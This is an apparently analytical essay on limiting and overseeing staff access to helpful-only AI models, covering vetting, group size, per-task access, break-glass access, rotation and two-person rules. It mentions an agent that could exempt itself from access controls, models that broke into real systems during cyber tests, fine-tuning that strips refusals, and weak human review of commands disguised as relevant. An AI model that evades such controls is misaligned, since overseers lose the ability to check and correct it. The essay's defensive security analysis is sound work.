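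US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins work under the Federal Select Agent Program. Before a person can handle these materials, the FBI carries out a security risk assessment, checking that person against criminal, immigration and other records. Some findings disqualify a person automatically, including a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or a past commitment to a mental institution. Approval lasts at most three years.

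Since 2012, laboratories have had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous biological agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The laboratory must judge the person's character and behaviour itself, in addition to the government's records check. It must also keep assessing people after they have access, and have a procedure for staff to report concerns about themselves or others.

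These rules exist largely because of the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his records and found a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from a clearance. Much of that history was already documented, but the army had not put it together.

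Even so, the US government's biosecurity advisers argued in 2009 against a national reliability programme for pathogen laboratories. They found too little evidence that such programmes reduce insider threats to justify the burden on research, and preferred to strengthen laboratories' existing practices. Serious insider attacks are so rare that it is very hard to measure whether a programme prevents them.

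An AI company could copy much of this. It could require people with access to report a threat or a new outside interest, let them give up access temporarily without penalty, and ask their managers to confirm regularly that nothing has changed. The medical review and the FBI check would be much harder to reproduce.

### Where vetting fails

The rarer malicious employees are, the more innocent people a check will flag for each one it catches. In 2003 the National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A lie-detector test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the examiners relaxed the test until only about 40 innocent people failed, they would miss eight of the ten spies. Better methods would improve these numbers, but any imperfect test involves the same tradeoff when nearly everyone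 is innocent.

Wrongly flagging a trustworthy employee may do less harm at an AI company than at an intelligence agency, because a researcher who can't use a helpful-only model can usually do other work. It is therefore reasonable to refuse access on weaker evidence than would justify a dismissal, unless colleagues treat every refusal as an accusation. This is another reason to cap the number of people with access, because people can then be turned down without coming under suspicion.

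The law also limits how a private employer can vet staff. In the United States, most private companies may not use lie detectors on staff, and disability law restricts medical questions. An employer that buys a background report needs the employee's written permission and must show them the report before using it against them. European data protection law limits how companies with offices in Europe can use criminal records. A company cannot get US security clearances for its staff on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor them, normally for classified work.

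Vetting for foreign pressure can easily become suspicion of foreigners. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had done their first degree in China, slightly more than had done it in the United States. A company that excluded everyone with a first degree from China would lose many of its best candidates, and could break laws against discrimination by national origin. It would also harm people based on thin evidence. US prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 with hiding ties to China, and dropped the case a year later.

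A rule based on citizenship would not have caught Ames or Montes, who were both American citizens. A company would do better to ask every candidate the same questions about who could pressure them, regardless of citizenship, and to refuse access only because of a specific finding. This would still be somewhat unfair to people with family under an authoritarian government, because they are easier to threaten.

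Well-prepared spies are the hardest people for vetting to catch. Ana Montes had agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she passed a lie-detector test in 1994. She showed no signs of financial strain and was good at her job. An AI company has weaker powers to investigate its staff than that agency, so it should expect vetting to stop careless people and amateurs more reliably than professionals.

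### How large the group should be

Vetting is unreliable, but a company can always admit fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of everyone else. That is about four times Google's dismissal rate in 2020. The chance of at least one case that year in a group of *n* people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance of at least one case in a year |
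|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 100 lowers the risk of misuse from 18.1% to 9.5%. Vetting would have to halve each person's chance of misuse to achieve the same reduction, and a company would struggle to tell whether it had, whereas it can already count its users.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A round of dismissals could anger many employees at once, or a foreign service could approach a whole team. If misuse clusters, the chance of at least one case is lower than in the table, but the chance of several together is higher. An intelligence service will also look for the most vulnerable member of the group rather than pick someone at random, and a larger group gives it more people to choose from.

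But a very small group has fewer people who might notice misuse. Suppose that each close colleague independently has a 10% chance of noticing misuse and reporting it. A person in a group of three has two colleagues, so there is a 19% chance that at least one of them reports the misuse. In a group of ten, with nine colleagues, the chance is 61%. Beyond that size, adding people helps less, because nobody works closely with everyone in a group of 200.

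With these made-up numbers, the yearly chance of misuse that nobody reports is still lowest for the small group. It is about 0.2% for three people, 0.4% for ten, and 7% for 200 people who each have nine close colleagues. A company that mainly worries about a lone employee therefore has little reason to enlarge the group to get more witnesses.

The result changes if the members of the small group are loyal to each other. If a chief executive personally chooses three people, they may all keep quiet about the same misuse, and the 10% chance of a report could fall almost to zero. The 0.1% figure is also for an ordinary employee, and there is no reason to think it applies to a leader who wants exclusive access. Against this threat, where the users come from matters more than how many there are. Ten people from three departments, with different managers and some sceptical of the company's plans,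 are much harder to organise into a conspiracy than ten people from the chief executive's office.

The group also has to be large enough to do the work. Anthropic's virology trial and expert red-teaming of Mythos Preview gave about two dozen people access to a helpful-only version, if nobody took part in both, and these tests covered only biological and chemical weapons. A company that allowed ten users in total would have to test less or rely on a few overworked people to judge everything. Safety researchers outside the group would also have to accept the group's account of what the model can do without checking it themselves.

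A few dozen users from several teams seems a more realistic target for a large company than ten or two hundred. Most testing comes in bursts before a release, so these users wouldn't all need access at once, and the company could rotate them through fewer places.

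## Granting, limiting and withdrawing access

Once a company has picked a few dozen trustworthy users, it has to decide how each of them reaches the model, what they can do with it, and when their access ends. No AI company seems to have published its full procedure, but most of the steps are standard security practice, and Anthropic has described some of the steps it takes.

### One request from start to finish

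A biologist might need a helpful-only model for a three-day virology trial. Even if her manager has sponsored the request and the security team has vetted her, the request should name the trial, because "safety research" would cover almost anything and nobody could later check her queries against it. Anthropic sets a much narrower purpose for the hackers in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find jailbreaks. They use accounts that Anthropic can monitor, and may test only eight harmful biology questions that it gives them. Their model still has its classifiers, but a company could define some staff trials just as narrowly, which would make any question outside the approved set easy to notice.

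She should also say which version of the model she needs. If an ordinary model would answer her questions and only the classifier blocks them, a classifier exemption is enough. If she is trying out a new marking scheme, an older and weaker model will probably do. Her approval should cover only that version, since its successor may be considerably more dangerous.

The company then allows answers about biology and keeps the classifiers running for every other subject, as Wybitul proposes. When the classifiers can't clearly assign an answer to a subject, he suggests letting the model answer, but with extra logging and a safety review before the user sees the result. He also considers training a separate model for each set of permissions, which would be very hard to get around because each model would lack the forbidden knowledge. He rejects this as impractical because a company might have to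 maintain dozens of models.

Someone other than the requester's manager approves the request, and a system turns on access after checking that the approval is recorded. No administrator or AI agent should be able to skip that check as a favour. The login and permission controls described in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) are mainly meant to protect model weights, but most of them would also suit a helpful-only model. Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent, but the company says the model has no permission to manage access controls. An agent with that permission could exempt itself or its user from them.

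The biologist logs in with a hardware key, a small device that works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. Anthropic also accepts logins to systems containing weights only from company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved. It requires people with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks. A thief who had the biologist's password would still need her key and her laptop, but these controls don't limit what she can do once she has logged in.

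She works in a dedicated environment cut off from the company's other systems. In 2026 Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during cyber tests run in an outside organisation's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic then asked the organisations that run such tests to keep the internet off by default, store access keys outside the environment, and check the setup before every evaluation. It says it does the same itself. In a biology trial the company would worry more about text getting out, so it could block copying and downloads. She could still photograph the screen, so the workspace prevents accidents better than it prevents theft.

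Query limits offer limited protection against someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A biologist running a legitimate trial could send dozens in an afternoon, so a daily limit that accommodated her work would also allow an attacker's queries. Limits help more against someone who copies thousands of answers to train another model.

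A time limit should be more effective. Three days is far less than the weeks or months that Anthropic expects an attacker to need, although it admits it can't be confident of that. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out without the model. A trained biologist would also need less help than a novice.

Her access should close automatically at the end of the third day. If the trial overruns, she asks for an extension and says why. The company has to answer such requests quickly, or its staff will learn to ask for two weeks when they need three days. It should also test that the access has ended, because records can be wrong, as when Anthropic's internal exemption flag spread to its contractors. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that its classifiers block the same content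 on each. A company could send a similar prompt through an expired account and see whether the model answers.

If an employee changes teams or resigns before the trial ends, their access should stop the same day. People who change teams are easier to miss than people who leave, because they keep their accounts and may keep every permission, while a leaver's account is closed. The company must also replace any shared access key the employee knew, or they could keep using the model without an account.

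In 2021, a former employee of the payments company Block downloaded reports about customers of its Cash App Investing service. The employee had needed access to the reports for the job, and Block had not removed that access when the employee left. Block had to contact about 8.2 million current and former customers.

### The NIST catalogue

A company can draw these steps from SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies select controls from it to protect their systems, and many private companies use it voluntarily. The current edition, the fifth, came out in 2020.

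Under AC-2, the control on accounts, an organisation must name someone to manage accounts, approve each request to create one, and specify what each user may do. It must also review accounts regularly and tell the account manager promptly when a user leaves, changes job or no longer needs access. Optional additions to AC-2 provide for closing temporary and emergency accounts automatically, disabling unused accounts, and cutting off people found to pose a significant risk.

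AC-6 covers least privilege. Under its additions, people with privileged accounts use ordinary ones for ordinary work, and the organisation regularly checks whether people still need their privileges. PS-4 and PS-5 cover staff who leave or transfer.

NIST leaves many of the numbers blank. An organisation that reviews accounts once a year and takes a month to close a leaver's account could say it follows AC-2 and PS-4. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets the numbers itself. For its most sensitive systems, it requires providers to review privileged accounts monthly and to cut off a person's access within an hour of their employment ending. If an AI company says it follows the NIST catalogue, we should ask what numbers it chose.

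NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general, where a privilege usually means permission to read certain files or change certain settings. An AI company has to decide for itself to count querying a helpful-only model as a privilege. Classifier exemptions are also privileges, but they are easy to overlook. If engineers keep the list of exempt users in a configuration file, separate from the account management system, a reviewer could check every account in the company without finding any of the exemptions.

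### Standing access and access opened per task

Suppose the biologist uses a helpful-only model for three days each month. Her account could reach the model all year with standing access, but only on 36 days if access were opened per task. Someone who stole her login at a random moment would then be unable to use the model about nine times out of ten.

Granting access per task does less to stop the biologist herself, because she can wait for her next trial or invent one. But she would have to give a false reason on the record, and someone else would have to accept it. She would also have access for only three days at a time.

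The main objection to requiring approvals is that they waste everyone's time. If 40 users each make two requests a month and each request takes an approver ten minutes, the total is about 13 hours a month, which a large company can spare. I expect boredom to be a bigger problem, because someone who has approved dozens of sensible requests may approve the next one without reading it.

A company can reduce the boredom by separating eligibility from use. It vets a person thoroughly once and puts her on a list, but being on the list doesn't give her access. When a task comes up, she states her reason and requests access for a fixed time. Microsoft sells a tool that manages administrators' privileges this way.

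Automated jobs, such as a program that generates harmful examples every night to train a classifier, can't wait for a manager to approve each run, so they will usually have standing access. The company can restrict these jobs to running approved code. Anyone who can change that code then has the jobs' access too, and belongs on the list of users.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they have cut standing access. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to it. It says fewer staff and automated programs now have standing access to the systems where it keeps its weights or its customers' data. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment. Neither company gave figures in these statements, so we can't tell how large the reductions were. Both statements also concern internal systems in general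 and don't specify who can query a helpful-only model.

OpenAI's experience suggests that tightening access late can delay work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, after the attack on Hugging Face the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. A significant number were still waiting when OpenAI described the changes in August, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It might have avoided some of this delay by approving workloads individually from the start.

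### Emergency access

Sometimes a normal request for access seems too slow. Suppose a jailbreak for biology questions spreads online on a Saturday night, while the approver is asleep. To judge how much damage the jailbreak does, an engineer has to compare the jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model, which is how Anthropic grades jailbreaks.

Security teams prepare for emergencies with break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm. The engineer enters a reason and gets access immediately, the system alerts the security team, and the access expires after a few hours. On the next working day, someone who doesn't report to the engineer reads the queries and decides whether the emergency was real. If nobody does this review, the engineer effectively has standing access and only has to enter a reason each time.

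Emergency access can easily become routine, as it has in some hospitals. Doctors may urgently need the records of a patient they don't normally treat, so many hospitals let them override the usual restrictions. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) examined a month of overrides at Norwegian hospitals. They found that staff had used the override on roughly half of the patients whose records they opened, which is too many for reviewers to check carefully.

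An AI company should need break-glass access much less often than a hospital does. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can train a new classifier against a jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but that putting it into production can take days. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that fixing the jailbreaks it had found privately took longer than it had hoped. When a fix takes that long, waiting ten minutes for an approver on night duty makes little difference. It would be simpler to pay approvers to work at night and keep break-glass access for when the approval system itself has failed.

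Stopping a runaway agent is more urgent, but it doesn't require an unrestricted model. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity that triggers a serious alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff need permission to stop a program to do this. A company can give that permission much more widely than access to an unrestricted model, because misusing it would at worst lose some work.

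### How Anthropic approves classifier exemptions

Anthropic has published more about exemptions for customers than about access for staff. It grants an exemption when a customer's legitimate work requires one. Reviewers consider whether the organisation is genuine, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In November 2025 Anthropic added a check on whether the organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. Anthropic has withheld some details of the process for safety reasons.

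Before 19 November 2025, an exemption for a large organisation covered everyone in it. Since then Anthropic has limited exemptions to individual employees who can show that they need one, though it still reviews the organisation's security as a whole. This is a clear improvement, because a pharmaceutical company with excellent security may also have thousands of employees in sales and accounting who have no need to ask about viruses.

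Even so, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions in February 2026, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also offers Claude Gov without the classifiers on secret and top-secret US government networks. It sets no limit on the number of users there, because the government has already vetted them and controls the networks and buildings they use. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold secret or top-secret clearances.

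At Google's 2020 dismissal rate, a group of 10,000 would produce two or three dismissals a year. That rate may not apply to scientists at a life sciences company, and the model these users get is still trained to refuse. But I doubt that anyone can vet 10,000 people closely. Anthropic's assessment has become slightly more cautious. In May 2025 it said an attacker was unlikely to exploit a trusted user's exemption. By February 2026 it considered this "unlikely, though not implausible", and it expected to give out more exemptions.

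A company could use the same two-level check for its own staff. It would approve a team's working environment once, then ask each member to show why they need the model. Staff exemptions could be far fewer than customer ones, since the company decides who does which job.

### RAND's recommendations and what companies claim

The advice to keep these numbers small predates the incidents of 2026. In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. It urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access them. It also recommended insider threat programmes and stronger protection for the interfaces through which people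 use a model, so that fewer people need the weights.

RAND was mainly concerned with theft. A company could follow its advice fully, giving only five people direct access to the weights, and still let a thousand employees query a helpful-only model through a well-protected interface. But the reasons for limiting how many people can access the weights also apply to how many can query the model.

Companies have since made security claims, though mostly about outsiders. Anthropic's claim to protect its weights excludes state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders. This sounds close to RAND's third level, which is meant to stop both cybercriminal groups and insiders, but Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. An angry employee with the right permission therefore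 falls outside what Anthropic claims to stop, even if the permission lasts only a day.

xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk management framework that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends security in line with RAND's second, third or fourth level, depending on what a model can do, which is weaker than claiming to have reached that level. Anthropic is at least candid in its definition about people who already have access, and under that definition it has to rely on choosing them well and limiting what they can do.

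### Rotation and mandatory leave

Rotation means replacing the people in a sensitive job at regular intervals. Banks use a milder version. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised them to keep staff in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Staff must also have no electronic access during that time. Because someone else does their work, a fraud that needs daily attention often comes to light.

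Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days of holiday in 2007. The bank discovered the bets the following January. John Rusnak, who hid $691 million in losses at the American bank Allfirst, had software that let him trade while he was on holiday, and leave does not expose hidden trading if the trader can keep trading.

Rotation can also break up private arrangements. An administrator may get used to extending a colleague's access without a proper request, and a replacement has no reason to continue the favour. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink tested the idea with a laboratory game in which some players could bribe others who acted as officials. Bribes fell significantly when the players changed partners in every round, because neither side could build trust. The mechanism seems likely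 to carry over to an AI company, although its staff are not much like students playing for small sums.

A successor may also find things that the previous person hid or forgot. For example, a new administrator reviewing the list of open exemptions will ask about any that nobody can explain.

Finally, rotation prevents people from becoming entrenched. Someone who has run the access system for five years may be the only person who understands it, which makes them hard to overrule. Rotation also makes it harder for a chief executive who wants exclusive access to keep the same loyal people in place, unless the chief executive picks their successors.

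This applies better to the people who run the access system than to the people who use the model. Kerviel had to keep disguising his positions, so taking time off risked exposing him. A biologist who has asked a model for something she shouldn't have, and copied down the answer, doesn't need to keep covering it up. Her queries stay in the log whether or not she goes on holiday, and someone who takes over her next trial probably won't see them.

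Rotating users also raises the chance of admitting an infiltrator, meaning someone who already intends to misuse the model when they arrive. Suppose a company has ten seats for users of a helpful-only model and fills them with new people every six months for three years. It admits 60 people instead of 10, although the total time with access is still 30 person-years. If each new person has a 0.1% chance of being an infiltrator, the chance of admitting at least one rises from 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0%, to 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%.

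This 0.1% applies once to each person admitted. The risk that an honest user later becomes malicious, because of a debt or a grievance, depends mostly on how long people have access. At 0.1% per person-year, that risk is about 3% over the three years under either arrangement.

Rotation gives an infiltrator at most six months of access instead of three years, but six months is still enough to do harm. Anthropic estimates that even a novice would need weeks or months of help, and an infiltrator with scientific training would need less. The shorter limit would help much more if the harm built up slowly. Replacing users this often seems a poor choice, especially since the company would have to train six times as many people, who would spend more of their time as beginners, when mistakes are most likely.

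A company has cheaper ways to get other people to look at the work. Twenty people could take turns in the ten seats. Or the ten could stay and each take two weeks of mandatory leave a year, and one extra person could cover the 20 weeks of absence if no one's leave overlapped.

| Arrangement over three years | People admitted | Chance of at least one infiltrator |
|---|---|---|
| Ten permanent users | 10 | 1.0% |
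| Ten users and one person covering their leave | 11 | 1.1% |
| Twenty people taking turns | 20 | 2.0% |
| Ten new people every six months | 60 | 5.8% |

Administrators and approvers are few, so rotating them adds fewer people, and a successor has more to find. They don't need to change every six months. Under the German federal government's anti-corruption rules, staff in especially vulnerable posts should generally not stay longer than five years. About two years seems reasonable for someone who can grant exemptions, with mandatory leave in between.

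### Recertification without replacement

Recertification removes people without bringing in new ones. Suppose three of the ten users can't justify their access at a review after the first year, and the company doesn't replace them. Ten people have still been admitted, so the chance of having let in an infiltrator stays at 1%, but the total time with access falls from 30 person-years to 24.

Unlike rotation, recertification doesn't put anyone new in the job, so two colleagues who are colluding can both pass every review. It also depends on the reviewer taking it seriously. A manager who can approve a list of forty names with one button will probably do so, because removing someone who turns out to need access causes an argument, while keeping someone who doesn't need it causes no immediate trouble.

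The company can make this less likely by having access lapse unless someone renews it. The reviewer should see when each person last used the model and for which task, and should have to write a reason for each renewal. Someone who hasn't used the model for three months can apply again when a task comes up. If the company already opens access per task, the review covers only the list of eligible people, and removing a name from it disrupts nobody's work.

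I think recertification every three months is better than rotation for most users. It isn't enough for the administrators, because reviewing their permissions won't reveal what they have done with them. When an administrator goes on leave, the person covering should compare every open exemption with the approval that is supposed to justify it, and close any that has none.

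## Two-person rules

An administrator who can grant access to a helpful-only model on his own can also grant it to himself. Vetting makes this less likely and mandatory leave may expose it later, but neither prevents it. Under a two-person rule he can't do this alone, because the system grants access only after a second authorised person approves.

### From nuclear weapons to the NSA

The US military developed the two-person rule in the 1950s and 1960s so that nobody could use a nuclear weapon alone. In 1958 a RAND study led by Fred Iklé examined how a disturbed or disloyal officer might set one off, and recommended requiring two people to arm a weapon. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre must also send the command.

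The Defense Department requires each person to be able to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. A guard who knows nothing about warheads might not notice if a technician took a forbidden step.

The NSA adopted the rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents in 2013. Administrators needed broad access to keep the systems running, and could copy files alone. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress it would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. Officials said they had modelled it on the handling of nuclear weapons. In August Alexander said the agency would also cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mostly by automating their work.

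In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully implemented several of its post-Snowden security measures. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA still had these gaps five years after Snowden, so an AI company's statement that it has a two-person rule is only weak evidence that the rule works.

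### Separation of duties

Under a two-person rule, two people take part in the same step, while separation of duties divides a process into steps and gives them to different people. NIST describes separation of duties as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system on their own. In its example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one.

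Separation of duties divides the steps of granting access among different people. When a biologist requests a helpful-only model, for example, her manager sponsors the request, the security team vets her, an approver decides, and an administrator turns on the access. But if the administrator's software lets him turn on access without an approval, he can bypass everyone else. A two-person rule on that last step would stop him from doing this alone. Separation of duties is still useful elsewhere. For example, NIST advises that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit records.

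NIST describes two versions of the two-person rule. Its glossary defines two-person control as continuous surveillance and control of sensitive material by at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. Its SP 800-53 catalogue describes a weaker form, dual authorisation, in which two people must approve an action but nobody has to watch it being carried out. The catalogue treats the two terms as synonyms, so a company could claim two-person control when it only requires a second person's approval.

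NIST recommends separation of duties for moderate- and high-risk systems, but none of its recommended sets of controls includes dual authorisation, so an organisation has to decide to add it. NIST also warns about requiring two people to approve actions that may be needed immediately for safety. For example, one person should always be able to stop a runaway agent.

### Where to require the second person

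A company could require a second person at several points between a request for access and the end of a project. The delays below are rough estimates that assume an approver is always on duty.

| Action | Delay | What the second person can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Minutes to a day, once per task | An administrator admitting himself or a friend |
| Opening a session | Minutes, or the whole session if the second person stays | Use of a stolen login, or secret use at night |
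| Sending a query | One or two minutes, possibly thousands of times | A single dangerous answer |
| Exporting results | Up to a few hours per batch | Hazardous text leaving the workspace in bulk |
| Fine-tuning | Up to a day per run | Someone secretly making a new unrestricted model |
| Changing or deleting logs | Up to a day, but rarely | Someone hiding earlier misuse |

Approving access takes little time, but it doesn't stop a user from misusing the model afterward. A second person who stays for each session can help with that. Each of the twelve Mythos Preview users in Anthropic's virology trial worked for 16 hours, so giving every participant an observer would have taken 192 hours of staff time, or 48 with one observer for every four participants. An observer in the room can also notice someone photographing the screen, which software can't prevent. This seems worth the staff time for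 a few days of unusually dangerous work, but hardly for routine testing.

Export approval takes less work because most of what leaves a test is harmless. A testing system can release scores automatically and hold only the model's text for review. The second person then reads a batch of classifier training examples before it goes to the engineers who need it. A user can still memorise a short answer, so this mainly protects against bulk copying.

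Fine-tuning needs a second person's approval because it is an easy way around all the other approvals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's reluctance to answer harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, so an approver who reads the data may miss the danger even when the researcher is honest. After each run, the company could automatically test whether the new model still refuses harmful requests, and restrict access to it if it doesn't.

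That would be tedious for researchers who fine-tune small models every day. The company could require approval only for models above a certain capability, since a helpful-only version of a weak model adds little to what the public already has.

### Why approving every query fails

Suppose 20 people are using the helpful-only model in the weeks before a release, and each sends 100 queries a day. If an approver needs two minutes to read a query and its answer, the 2,000 queries take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Automated tests would take even longer to review, since a single test with 1,000 questions, each asked five times, would take one approver about a month.

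The approvers would also have to be experts, because someone with no training in virology can't tell whether a question about a virus belongs in the trial. They would have to read the answers as well as the questions, since the danger lies in the answers. Eight more people would then spend their days reading hazardous material, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping the group small.

Even if a company paid for all this, the approvers would probably become inattentive. At Anthropic, Claude Code usually asks an employee for approval before running a command that isn't on the employee's approved list. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 says this review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The company thinks this is probably because almost none of the commands are malicious, so people become less careful. Most users had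 also set the tool to approve code changes automatically.

In that case a person was checking a program, and people may be more careful when they check a colleague. But someone approving access to a helpful-only model would face the same long run of legitimate requests.

It would be better to approve the questions in advance. The biologist submits her list, a second biologist reads it once, and the system lets those questions through. For exploratory work, where nobody can write the list beforehand, a classifier could hold for review only the queries that seem unrelated to the stated task. If it held one in 200, an approver would have ten to read on a day with 2,000 queries, which would take about 20 minutes.

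### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among them. Its 2026 reports describe the rule slightly more broadly. In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve requests for access to "model weights and other sensitive resources".

The rule clearly covers weights, presumably including those of helpful-only models. Whether it covers querying such a model depends on what counts as a sensitive resource, which Anthropic doesn't define publicly. This matters because once someone with approval has loaded a helpful-only model onto a server, anyone with permission to call that server can query the model.

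When Anthropic describes its reduced-refusal models in its February risk report, it explains what staff use them for and how they behave, but doesn't mention a second approver. This suggests that queries don't generally need one, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic could have a separate, unpublished rule for helpful-only models.

Even for weights, we don't know how often the second person is involved. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider allows for staff with persistent access, who may have needed a colleague's approval only once. Anthropic has also withheld some details of the control. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted its caveats on six of its ten main security controls without saying which six.

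OpenAI requires more than one person to approve entry to an environment containing weights, but its 2024 post likewise doesn't extend this rule to people who query a model from outside that environment.

It is also unclear who decides what needs a second approval. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed the controls of a generic AI company from public documents. They found plenty about how companies enforce access rules, but nothing about who is responsible for writing them. A company may well have such a person and not say so. If no one is responsible, people can add reasonable exceptions to the two-person rule one at a time until it covers very little. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code review won't catch this, because reviewers judge individual changes rather than their combined effect.

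### How much a second person reduces the risk

Suppose again that each person has a 0.1% chance of becoming a wrongdoer in a given year. Without a second person, one wrongdoer is enough to cause harm. With one, the simplest way to defeat the rule is for two wrongdoers to work together. If people go wrong independently, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least two is

1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

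This is about 0.005% for 10 people and about 1.7% for 200. These figures overstate the danger, because two independent wrongdoers would also have to find each other, and a biologist who secretly wants to make a weapon has no safe way to find out that a colleague wants the same.

But people who cheat together are usually not independent. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2022 that more than half of the fraud cases it surveyed involved two or more people. Suppose a wrongdoer asks one colleague to approve a bad request, and one colleague in ten would agree, perhaps as a favour or for money. In a group of 10, the chance of misuse is then about 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, which is about twenty times the chance with two independent wrongdoers.

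| Situation | 10 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrongdoer, no second person required | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| At least two independent wrongdoers | 0.005% | 1.7% |
| A wrongdoer asks one colleague, who agrees one time in ten | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The rule still reduces the risk about tenfold in a group of 10, which is a large benefit for a few minutes' delay. But anyone who assumes independence will think it reduces the risk about two hundredfold.

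A wrongdoer might also ask one colleague after another. If each of nine colleagues has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, there is a 61% chance that at least one does. That would leave a yearly risk of about 0.6%, not far below the risk with no rule. The danger of being reported stops this. If half of those who refuse also report the request, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports falls to about 18%. A company therefore needs to give staff a clear duty to report such requests and to protect those who do.

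The same calculation applies to approvers who are careless rather than corrupt. If an approver passes half of all bad requests because they don't read them properly, a yearly risk of 1% in a group of 10 falls only to 0.5%. If they pass 95%, it falls only to 0.95%. Careless approval is probably the bigger problem at most companies, since it doesn't require two people to conspire.

A second person also gives less protection against coercion than one would expect from the figures, because a well-organised group that knows it needs two people can threaten both. The Northern Bank robbers, for example, held the families of two employees hostage.

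### How approval goes wrong

The most common problem with two-person rules is habit. In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles before take-off, but they skipped the checks or relied on someone else's. The warheads were missing for about 36 hours before anyone noticed.

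Hospitals provide better data. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at a children's hospital where two nurses had to check many of the medicines. Of 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 received an independent one. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the calculated dose. The mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it.

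This was an observational study of mistakes, so it can't show how well a second person stops deliberate misuse. But it is a good reason to require approval for only a few actions, and to make the approver reach their own conclusion. An approver could see the task and the requested permissions first, and decide whether they match before reading the requester's argument.

A recorded reason helps if the approver has to write it. A later reviewer can't tell from "Approved" or a copy of the request whether the approver looked at the scope. A sentence such as "the trial needs answers about one virus family, and the access covers only that" shows that they did, and having to write it makes it awkward to approve a request they haven't read.

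Rank can also keep the second person from stopping a mistake. At Tenerife in March 1977, the flight engineer of a KLM jumbo jet asked whether another plane was still on the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, said it was clear and continued the take-off. The engineer didn't press the point, and the collision killed 583 people.

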